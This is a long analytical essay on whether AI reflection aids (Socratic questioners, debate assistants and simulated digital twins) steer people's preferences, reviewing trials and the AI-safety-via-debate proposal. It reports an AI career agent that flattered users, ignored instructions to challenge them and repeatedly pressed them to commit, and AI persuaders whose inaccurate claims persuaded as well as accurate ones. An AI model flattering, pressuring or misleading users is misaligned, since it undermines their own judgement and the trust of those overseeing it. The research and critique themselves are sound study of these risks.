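Li and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and two with ties to MIT, released the results of a much larger trial in October 2026. They assigned each of 1,173 Americans to discuss work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone read a short factual introduction and rated their agreement with their assigned policy from 1 to 7.

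For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to the reflector. Others wrote answers to the questions the reflector was supposed to explore: what they thought and why, what they knew and were assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes in groups of three, and gave a final rating. There were 391 groups, and the members of each group had all done the same seven-minute activity.

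The reflector seems to have improved the discussions, which was the main aim. A language model scored the discussions for qualities such as well-supported arguments and attempts to find agreement. Groups that had used the reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written. The ratings matter more for the observer problem.

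| | Reflector | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change from first rating to last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

More than one in six people changed their rating after a video that had nothing to do with the policy. Some may have kept thinking about the introduction, and others may have picked a neighbouring number the second time. The reflector raised the share who changed their rating by 12.7 percentage points compared with the video, and by 7.1 points compared with writing. As with Ana, the measured influence depends on the reference policy.

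The comparison with writing is more informative because both groups had the same three topics to think about, so the difference must come from something the conversation added. This could be the follow-up questions, the opposing considerations, or the feeling that someone was waiting for an answer. Some of the difference could also come from outside information. The reflector suggested searching when people asked it for a fact, and its users reported looking things up more often than the other groups did.

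The ratings alone can't show which of these changes were improvements. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that someone whose rating moves from 7 to 4 after a short conversation with an AI system may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to a system that seems authoritative.

In one transcript, a participant supported the Medicaid requirement because people who want help from the government should contribute to society, and later remarked that health is the greatest source of wealth. The reflector asked how the principle applied if people need to be healthy to work. The participant found the question "somewhat circular" and kept the same rating, but lowered it by a point after the group discussion. The principle and the remark about health both came from the participant, but the reflector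 chose to set one against the other.

In a conversation about facial recognition, the reflector supplied a reason itself. It told a participant worried about privacy that a supporter might see quickly identifying suspects as a necessary trade-off for public safety. The participant acknowledged the benefit but stayed at 1, the strongest level of opposition.

The reflector also left out some questions. The written exercise asked everyone what they didn't know, but the reflector did not have to ask this. Of those who wrote, 41.7% admitted to a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of those who talked to the reflector. People who admitted to a gap rated their understanding of the policy at about 4.2 out of 7, while the others rated theirs at about 5. Some of those who admitted to a gap probably knew less to begin with. But Li and colleagues found that writing lowered people's average rating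 of their own understanding and talking to the reflector did not. This fits the idea that asking people what they don't know makes them feel less sure of their knowledge.

### Whether the reflector steered people

By the end of the experiment, people in all three conditions had moved by similar amounts. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that the reflector does not "systematically steer or over-influence participants". They are more cautious in their ethics statement, where they say that even a carefully designed neutral system could subtly and unintentionally steer public opinion.

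The inference is weak because the group discussion came in between. Among those who had watched the video, the discussion moved ratings by an average of 0.70 points, more than the reflector had moved its users beforehand. If the reflector had pushed people in some direction, ten minutes of talking with two other people could easily have masked that effect. Someone like Ana might use a reflector alone and act on the result. For her, the relevant figures are those from before the discussion, and those did differ.

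Similar totals also don't prove that the reflector had no effect on total movement, since a study can be too small for a real difference to reach significance. With about 390 people in each condition, the margin of error is at least 0.14 standard deviations either way, about as large as the increase in empathy for opponents (0.15) that Li and colleagues attribute to the reflector. To support a claim of equality, they would have had to decide how small a difference counts as negligible and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

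A more basic problem is that these totals measure how far people moved but not in which direction. The average movement is one point whether a hundred people each move one point toward a policy or fifty move one point toward it and fifty move one point away, although only the first case looks like a push. Li and colleagues report that the overall direction of change was similar in all three conditions, with people turning somewhat against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement. This is better evidence than the totals, but it again covers the whole experiment, including the discussion. They report only the size of the changes before the discussion.

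The reflector does not appear to have drawn people toward the middle. Before the discussion, its users held views about as extreme as those of people who had watched the video. On a scale from 0 to 3, the confidence interval rules out a drop in extremity of more than 0.07 points. Extremity had to be checked separately because the reflector knew each person's starting position and could raise considerations on the other side. If it had moderated both supporters and opponents, the two effects would have largely cancelled out in the average direction of change.

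The trial showed no sign that the reflector steered people toward a particular side, but it can't rule out some steering before the discussion. It did provide good evidence that seven minutes of neutral questions changed more answers than seven minutes of writing. Most users agreed that the reflector had stayed neutral and that they had felt in control. Their ratings are some evidence of neutrality, since people might well notice if a system argued with them, but they are less likely to notice if it left out a question.

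### Four days with a career agent

Serena Soh and colleagues ran a longer trial in 2025, first with 165 students and then with 277 Americans recruited online, 224 of whom completed it. Participants spent four days reflecting on their careers. They chose a goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Some did this in conversation with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and the others answered nearly identical questions in an online journal.

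In the larger study, summarized in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), people who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and had more doubts than people who had kept a journal. The differences were small, with standardized effects between 0.05 and 0.07 on three measures of commitment and 0.04 on doubt. The agent's users were also slightly more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options.

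Soh and colleagues wanted their program to help people settle on a career path, so less commitment disappointed them. But lower commitment could mean that people had moved either closer to their reflective preferences or further from them, because some people may be right to doubt a plan they made after four days. In either case, the groups' average endpoints differed depending on whether they answered an agent or a form, even though both groups covered the same topics in the same order and wrote roughly the same amount.

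### Praise and pressure to decide

To find out why, Nepal and colleagues audited all 17,930 turns of conversation from both studies. They released the audit in September 2026, before its publication in the proceedings of a 2027 conference. Two people labelled a sample of turns by what the agent or participant was doing. Language models whose labels matched theirs well enough then labelled the rest.

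In the larger study, the developers told the agent to keep its replies to one or two sentences, to ask "gently challenging" questions, and not to "automatically validate everything the user says". It kept to the length limit in 72% of its turns, but it challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns and validated what they said in 51.7%. More than half of the participants never received a challenge. In the student study, the instructions didn't mention challenges, and the agent made them in 1.1% of its turns, so asking for challenges seems to have made no difference.

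Both figures need some care because the human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, and the label for validation also covered brief openings such as "Great". Without these openings, the validation share falls to about a third.

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic reflection partner could change where a person's reflection ends by rewarding some answers more than others. The agent praised about half of participants' turns when they were exploring options, describing a problem or barely answering, but 67% when they committed to a plan. It also asked people to choose between options while praising one of them.

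Nepal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which sycophantic replies made people surer they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They expected that praise might explain the trial's result, but found no link between how much praise participants received and their outcomes. People who received more praise did report more doubt about their careers, but they had started with more doubt, and the link disappeared once Nepal and colleagues adjusted for this.

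This offers only limited reassurance. The agent praised every participant in at least 24% of its turns, so there was no group without praise for comparison. The coders also could not tell whether the agent had endorsed a bad career plan, which may be the more harmful kind of sycophancy.

Pressure to decide is a better candidate. The agent had instructions to get a decision at each stage, and it asked for one about ten times per participant. In about 15% of their replies, participants didn't choose, and the agent almost always asked again. For example, it asked one participant whether seeking advice or applying widely would be the better way to find a well-paid job. The participant said a combination of both. The agent approved of the answer but asked which felt like the right next step, and the participant guessed seeking advice, "maybe next week".

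Just over half of these second requests produced a commitment. Coders rated from 1 to 5 how firmly people worded their commitments, and those that followed a second request averaged 3.82, about half a point below the others. A system that recorded that participant's endpoint as "seek advice first" would have replaced a considered answer with a weaker one that fitted the question.

In the larger study, participants who received more total requests from the agent to make a decision also reported more doubt at the end, after adjustment for initial doubt, age and gender (standardized coefficient 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). Repeated requests alone had a weaker association with doubt that was not statistically significant.

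These links are observational, and an indecisive person would both prompt the agent to ask again and be more likely to end the study in doubt. Adjusting for initial doubt only partly addresses this. The link between repeated requests and final doubt was also the only one of 32 such associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It is based on 107 people, and it was weaker and not significant in the smaller student study. An experiment could test the explanation by limiting some agents to one request per decision. Nepal and colleagues recommend such a limit anyway. They would also have the agent accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, much as participants using the journal could write "both" and move on.

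The audit also casts some doubt on how far developers can rely on instructions to be neutral. Most instructions meant to make a Socratic questioner neutral concern its manner, such as not praising a position or implying that one view is more enlightened. GPT-4o largely ignored such instructions. Newer models may comply better, and Li and colleagues used a different model with much more detailed instructions. But they judged the reflector's neutrality from its users' ratings, and the career agent's failure to challenge people would have been hard for any one user to detect.

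### Questions in place of assertions

A system that asks questions without asserting anything has two advantages over one that argues for a conclusion. It can't give Ana a false fact or an opinion to defer to, and she can recognise the reasons in the final record as ones she gave and correct any that aren't. She may not catch every error, though, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments missed about half of the changes to their answers.

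The questions can still disturb Ana, perhaps more than a written argument would, because she has to produce an answer. The system also still selects which topics she considers, and this is harder to object to when it only asks questions. If it spends five of its seven minutes asking about her career, it can imply that her career matters more than she thought without making a claim she could dispute.

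A questioner that refuses to assert anything may leave a person's mistakes uncorrected. If Ana overestimates the price of a carer, a questioner could ask how she knows it, but it would have little reason to unless it suspected that she was wrong. It would then be using its own knowledge to choose the question, as Socrates did. If it ignored what it knew, she would reach her endpoint by relying on a mistake. Li and colleagues' reflector had no access to a search engine and suggested a search only when someone asked for a fact. Ana wouldn't ask about a price she thought she knew.

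A person's values can limit her in the same way. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues discuss Leuenberger's worry that a personalised AI advisor will narrow people's moral development by working only from their existing commitments. They add that in the deepest moral disagreements, reasoning better from one's own values isn't enough, and people need to engage with a coherent view that rejects those values. A Socratic questioner can ask Ana to imagine how someone with such a view would see her decision. But she would have to construct the opposing case herself, and would probably make a weaker case than someone who believed it would.

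## Debate assistants

A debate assistant gives Ana the opposing case, which a Socratic questioner leaves her to build herself. Two AI systems, or one system playing both parts, argue opposite sides of her question, one for moving home and the other for staying. Ana listens, perhaps questions each side, and gives a verdict, which becomes her endpoint.

Ana states the verdict herself, so the system doesn't have to infer it from a model of her. Hearing the arguments still disturbs her, perhaps a good deal. The design's main attraction is that each side has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

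### The 2018 proposal

The design comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two systems answer a question and then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so if one system makes an error or hides something important, the other can win by pointing it out. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

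"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This continues until one side doesn't expect any further statement to change the person's mind. The systems follow only the line of argument that decides the answer, without listing everything relevant, such as the beaches and the temperatures.

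Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on a vast tree of possible games, which no amateur could check. But an amateur can count the score at the end of one game between strong players, and the result is evidence about the opening. In a debate with only two moves, Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's answer, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's decision, which equals 1 when Alice wins. The formula means Alice has some answer that wins whatever Bob replies. Each extra move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With enough moves and perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems computers can solve with limited memory but unlimited time.

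Irving and colleagues wanted to use the debate game for training, after which a system could give its opening answer without a debate. A debate assistant still holds the debate and shows it to the person whose preferences are in question.

### From refuting lies to cancelling influence

The hope is that the two sides will influence Ana equally in opposite directions, so that the effects cancel and the verdict is her own.

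When one side lies, Irving and colleagues expect the game to favour the honest side rather than balance the two, because the liar has to keep the lie consistent with other facts. But if one system tells Ana that her father needs her and the other tells her that she has worked for years towards her promotion, both may be telling the truth. In that case neither has a lie to refute, so honesty gives neither an advantage.

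A debate could still track a preference that Ana already had, and the vacation example relies on this. If the person can rank any two destinations, Alice's only safe opening is the best one, since Bob would beat any other by naming something better. But Francene's preferences are circular, so no opening is safe even though she can compare any two of her three cities. Bob beats New York with Los Angeles, Los Angeles with San Francisco, and San Francisco with New York. The second speaker always wins, and Alice's opening determines where Francene goes.

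The PSPACE result has a similar limit. It assumes a problem that has an answer, and shows that someone could choose a judge who would make perfect play lead to that answer. Here the judge has to be Ana, and nobody has the answer. Perfect play before a judge with her reactions would still produce a winner, but the winner might change if the debate had another round or the other side went first.

The number of debaters can also matter. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models debaters who know the true answer and mainly want the human to choose them. When several give the winning answer, the human picks one of them at random. In one version, the debaters also slightly prefer the human to be wrong, and the true answer is slightly easier to support. All of them then give the true answer if their number is even and the false answer if it is odd. Sornwanee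 can identify the second result as a failure because the model specifies which answer is true. If two panels gave Ana opposite advice, each unanimously, she couldn't tell which panel had failed.

Irving and colleagues recognised that someone could trust debate to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions. They called for experiments on value judgements. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses debates to train language models, similarly warns that a judge model may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk when there is no objective truth to check the verdict against.

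### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers. They compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 sessions and a single adviser in another 448. Each session had three rounds, in which the judges could ask questions.

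Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, including the history of supersonic aircraft, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They divided 507 people among five formats, two of which appear below. About half of those in each format began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

| Topic and format | Correct before | Correct after |
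|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but a single adviser did not. The larger gain is less impressive than it looks because there were only two answers to choose from, so people who were guessing would tend to move from 41% back towards 50% on a second try. Carro and colleagues got a better result, 65.3%, by pooling several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. Ana can't do the same, because other people's verdicts wouldn't be evidence of what she wants.

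In the COVID-19 study, about half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the single adviser argued for the wrong one. Among people with mainstream views, participants switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of all single-adviser sessions but only 8.6% of debates. For the sceptics, debate's advantage over the single adviser was smaller and not statistically significant.

If nobody knew which claims were true, the same data would show only that people changed their answers in about a quarter of the debates and more than a third of the sessions with one adviser. Rahman and colleagues could have concluded that debate moved people less often, but not that it moved them in a better direction. If Ana's verdict is meant to constitute the answer, researchers have only this kind of evidence. Fewer changes could mean that the influences cancelled out, as hoped, or that two conflicting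 experts left people confused and they kept their original answer.

An earlier study did use questions of value, though with a language model as the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and acknowledged that they couldn't compute accuracy. When different models debated the same question with simultaneous statements, the judge picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, which Carro and colleagues attribute largely to its prior beliefs. If Ana's verdicts were that consistent, it could mean that the debate had revealed her own view or that it had made little difference.

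### The force of one advocate

Debate is meant to counter the influence of a single adviser. In earlier experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

The best evidence of how persuasive one advocate can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 and since revised. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat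 did, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims per conversation strongly predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

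This supports having an opponent, who can challenge false claims that Ana would miss. It also suggests limiting how much each side can write, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026 with a cap of 100 words per turn. But even with a cap, one side may have more facts to cite. The assistant arguing for staying can cite salaries, promotion rates and the price of a carer, while the one arguing for moving may have to rely on what Ana owes her father. If people respond to the number of claims, some values will be harder to argue for than others, however skilled the advocate.

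When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An endpoint recorded when a debate ends could therefore be largely temporary, although Ana might have left her job before the effect faded. The verdict could also miss some of the debate's effect on her. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that their effects on attitudes didn't correlate with their effects on behaviour.

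These AI systems had instructions to persuade and faced no rival, so the results don't show what happens when two of them argue against each other. A smaller experiment suggests that equally skilled advocates might still have unequal effects. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from particular political values. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, and some with more extreme views became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. If Ana reacted that way, the advocate that disagreed with her might push her further from its position.

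Ana could also argue one side herself and have an AI system argue the other. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own political position against an AI opponent softened it more than people who wrote an essay alone (a standardized difference of 0.43). The system's position may shift too. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated a language model set up to disagree with them. Their opinions shifted slightly, while the model's responses changed substantially.

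### Influences that opposition leaves in place

Someone has to choose the question that the assistants debate. "Should Ana move home?" and "How should the family look after her father?" lead to different debates, and assistants debating the first question have little reason to replace it with the second.

It also matters who chooses the positions. In the 2018 design, the systems pick their own answers and may pick the same one. If Ana would rather have her father move in with her, a strong debater should open with that. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, and a simple debate assistant would do the same. Once the sides are fixed, neither debater gains by mentioning a better option. In the vacation example, if Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii would have beaten both of the original answers.

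Debaters have nothing to gain from raising considerations that help neither side. For example, Ana may be too tired to make a good decision this month. A friend might tell her so, but neither debater would win by suggesting that she wait. The debaters may also share a framing. If both describe the choice as duty against ambition, neither will point out that Ana might want to spend time with her father for its own sake, or that her job might be a duty too. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to frame a choice the same way.

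Following one line of argument is also a problem when several considerations matter at once. Irving and colleagues suggest that one system could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work otherwise. Ana's considerations don't just add up, because she halves the weight of anything that opposes her current leaning.

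The speaking order can decide Ana's verdict. She ends at +0.2 and moves if the advocate for moving speaks first, but ends at −0.2 and stays if the speakers swap places. Irving and colleagues propose holding the debate in both orders and having the human judge which side did better overall. Over many judges and questions, this can balance out a bias towards the first or second speaker. For Ana, it would show that her verdict depends on the order, but not which verdict is hers. Hearing the first debate would also affect how she hears the second.

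It is hard to predict which speaker the order will favour. Ana's rule favours the first speaker, but the model that judged moral dilemmas in 2025 favoured the second when that speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument. Having both sides write at the same time removes that advantage, though Ana still has to read one statement before the other.

Advocates of unequal skill can hide the problem. Suppose the advocate for moving is eloquent enough to raise the weight of duty from 0.4 to 1.0, while career stays at 0.4. If duty comes first, Ana ends at 1.0 − 0.2 = +0.8. If career comes first, she ends at −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1. She moves home in both cases, as she would for any duty weight above 0.8. A developer who tested the assistant by swapping the speakers would get the same verdict both times and might conclude that the decision was Ana's own, even though one advocate's skill had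 produced it.

Irving and colleagues would match the advocates by using the same model for both. But identical models may still argue one side better. In the 2025 study, all four of the models that debated were more persuasive when defending the position they had favoured beforehand. The judge may just have shared their views, since another model rated their arguments for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant. Under either explanation, using two copies of a model may not make a debate on values even.

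Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If the opinion still switches sides with each statement at the end, the debate isn't working. This is a sensible check on a factual question, but asking partway through could change Ana's answer. The lawyers and laypeople who rated a suspect's guilt halfway through the evidence gave more weight to the evidence that followed.

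### Making omissions contestable

A defender of debate can accept all of this and reply that the alternatives are worse. No way of questioning Ana is privileged, so a debate only has to improve on what a lone questioner would do. A debate is likely to raise more considerations, and each side can contest what the other leaves out. If a Socratic questioner never mentions Ana's sister, nobody objects. In a debate, the advocate for staying has a reason to mention her, and the advocate for moving has a reason to add that the sister works nights. If Ana overestimates the price of a carer, the side hurt by the mistake will want to correct it.

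This reply is strong when the omission favours one side, and the COVID-19 experiment supports it for factual errors. The reply also applies to Ana's own questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a model's answers can steer what a person asks next. A lone adviser could lead Ana away from a weak point this way, but an opponent would have a strong reason to lead her back to it.

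More considerations can also be presented in more orders, and a longer debate gives two skilled persuaders more time to persuade Ana. An assistant could therefore correct her mistakes better than a lone questioner and still strongly influence how she weighs her father against her career.

Debate offers one way to avoid forcing a verdict. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could do better in the time available. In their example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. A system could likewise argue that Ana has no settled preference between moving and staying. If judges accepted such arguments too readily, every hard question would end in an admission of ignorance, and people would notice. Irving and colleagues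 concede that the opposite failure is harder to detect, because a system that should have admitted ignorance may give a confident answer that its opponent can't defeat.

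## Sealed simulation of a person's reflection

A Socratic questioner and a debate assistant have to talk to Ana, and the conversation may change her. In a sealed simulation, a computer model of Ana does the reflecting instead, and she hears nothing until the reflection reaches an endpoint. The best-known versions are thought experiments about AI systems with a near-complete understanding of human minds. But researchers can already test a crude version, because language models can imitate individual people from records of their answers.

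### Building and running the model

An operator builds a model, ŝ, of Ana's starting state from available records, such as her messages, past decisions, questionnaire answers or, in principle, a brain scan. The operator then sets the conditions of reflection. For example, the simulated Ana might get accurate prices for carers, a month of free time and a friend to talk to. The operator runs the model under a questioning policy, π, and reads off what the simulated Ana prefers when the policy stops. The output, E(ŝ, π), is an estimate of what the real Ana would want on reflection.

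If a system understood Ana well enough, it might predict where the simulated reflection would end without running the model, much as a chess player can see that a position is lost without playing the remaining moves. This would take less computing power, but the prediction could be wrong even if the model was accurate.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most famous proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is about humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world should be given the goal of fulfilling what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The system would work out these wishes from its knowledge of people's minds and act on those strongly shared across many people's extrapolations.

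Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this his volition. It is easy to find in this case, because a Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the actual Fred. But Fred is also a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Finding out how he would want someone to program a powerful AI would require extrapolating through years of education. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible Freds would probably end up writing different AIs.

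He calls the procedure that turns knowledge of a person into a volition the "dynamic", and points out that the name guarantees nothing. Someone could give the same name to a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

Yudkowsky suggests judging an extrapolation by its spread, muddle and distance, though he calls these measures ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, which would be high if Ana moved home in 60% of extrapolations and stayed in the rest. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

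If spread and muddle are too high, the system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely. Yudkowsky also wants distance and spread to weaken positive instructions more than warnings. Suppose our distant future selves would very probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

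These precautions partly answer the argument that no questioning policy is neutral. A system that measured spread could report that Ana's reflection might reach either conclusion. But someone still has to design the dynamic. Yudkowsky doesn't want it to extrapolate the person Ana would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell, so the simulated Ana needs company, and the choice of company may affect which preferences she ends up with. He also thinks the dynamic might leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television.

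He would settle such questions by extrapolating people in the way they wish to be extrapolated. This proposal is open to Carlsmith's objections to letting the person choose the procedure.

### Indirect normativity

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, an entry in the forum's wiki, defines this as an attempt to specify an AI system's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function over possible worlds:

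U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealized process of reflection

The AI system would then choose the action with the highest expected value of U. To help Ana, it would compare the worlds in which she moves with those in which she stays. But the formula doesn't specify the idealized process, and the result could depend on it.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a process mathematically. His definition starts with a detailed record of what a person perceives and does, and uses the simplest program that reproduces the record as a model of that person. It then places the modelled person in an imaginary environment with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as she likes. Her final output determines the AI system's goal. No real computer could carry out the whole process, so the system would have to reason about its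 likely result.

Christiano claimed only that this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The modelled person might sensibly use the powerful computer to build AI assistants that help her think. She would then face the observer problem inside the simulation, because the questions and arguments her assistants chose could affect her conclusions.

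### What sealing removes

While the simulation runs, nothing in it can disturb the real Ana. The simulated Ana may picture her father falling and be unable to stop thinking about it, but this doesn't affect the real Ana's sleep. Nobody flatters the real Ana, wears her down or presses her to decide.

The operator can also return the model to ŝ, try another policy and compare E(ŝ, π) with E(ŝ, π′), which nobody can do with the living Ana. This ability may be the strongest argument for the design.

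Sealing protects Ana only from the start of the run until someone tells her the result, and building the model may change her before the run starts. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset for modelling more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. Answering 500 questions about duty and ambition might change Ana. An operator could avoid this by using messages she had already written, but she didn't write them to explain what she would want after careful thought.

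The living Ana also keeps changing during the run. If her father has a fall that week, the simulation will describe the preferences of someone who doesn't know about it.

### What sealing leaves in place

Selection remains, because the operator still chooses the considerations, their order, the length of the reflection and the stopping rule. Sealing may make selection harder to correct. In a live conversation, Ana can bring up her sister herself or complain that the questions are one-sided. The simulated Ana can do this only if the model includes whatever would lead the real Ana to do it.

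Misrepresentation also remains, and it can hide the effects of selection. So far, Ana's duty to her father has counted +0.4 and her career −0.4. Now suppose she could also pay for a carer, which counts −0.3 because it makes moving less necessary. The operator's model has all three weights right, but omits Ana's habit of halving any consideration that opposes her current leaning. The simulated Ana therefore just adds them up:

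0.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.3

The simulation's sum is the same in every order, so an operator who tried all six orders might report that Ana's preference for staying is policy-independent. But the real Ana's conclusion depends on the order. If duty came first, she would end at +0.05 and move.

An operator could easily make this mistake. If the records covered only occasions when Ana was undecided and a single consideration came up, they would show shifts of +0.4, −0.4 and −0.3, which a model with halving and one without it would fit equally well. Christiano's rule of taking the simplest program would then favour the model without halving. To tell the models apart, the operator would need a record of how Ana reacted to a consideration that opposed a leaning she already had.

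Measuring the spread across simulated runs would not expose the error either, because the system would calculate it from the same model, and changing the order would not increase it. Agreement among the runs is therefore good evidence about Ana only if the model reproduces whatever makes her path-dependent.

The operator could also make the opposite error and report that Ana's endpoint depends on the wording when it doesn't. This could happen if her model overreacted to wording, as some models seemed to in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*.

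### The accuracy of digital twins

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that uses a record of one person's answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. *Twin-2K-500* built its twins with GPT-4.1-mini and tested them on 17 tasks. The twins were 71.72% accurate on average, or 87.67% as accurate as people were at matching their own earlier answers, which implies that people matched themselves about 82% of the time. More than a dozen ways of building the twins gave similar accuracy.

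A figure like 72% can be misleading. If 70% of people would give the same answer to a question, a program that gives that answer for everyone is 70% accurate without capturing any differences between people. Correlations across people are a better test of whether a program captures those differences. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes, twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only 0.20 on average, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins did little better than the same language model without the personal records.

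The twins' errors also followed a pattern. In one of the studies, they were far more accurate about the definitions of consumer fees than the people they represented. Their judgments of fairness were close to the human average but varied less than people's did. They also exaggerated the link between being conservative and opposing regulation, perhaps because the two often go together in the text language models are trained on.

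Ana overestimates the price of a carer, and her twin might well know the correct price. Although the operator wants to correct this mistake anyway, a twin that never held the false belief can't show how Ana would react to losing it. She might be relieved, or she might realise that the price had been an excuse. A twin with more consistent politics or family loyalty than Ana's would also lack some of the conflict she needs to think through.

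*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) points out that a twin that matches the pattern across one person's answers may not match the differences between people on a single question. Ana's twin might correctly rank her family above her income without capturing whether she cares more about her family than most people do.

For similar reasons, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) treats a twin's ability to stand in for people as something to test separately for each quantity researchers want to estimate. According to the paper, it is unresolved whether twins contain enough information about individuals to be of much use in later studies. On this approach, a twin that predicted Ana's shopping well would still need a separate test before anyone used it to predict her reflection.

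### Predicting changes of mind

Most tests of twins measure whether they can reproduce answers that people have already formed. A sealed simulation has to predict how someone's answers would change. Accurately predicting people's answers after reflection doesn't prove that it can, because many answers stay the same. In Li and colleagues' trial, about 70% of the people who talked to the reflector gave the same rating afterwards, so a twin that repeated each person's original rating would have been right about all of them.

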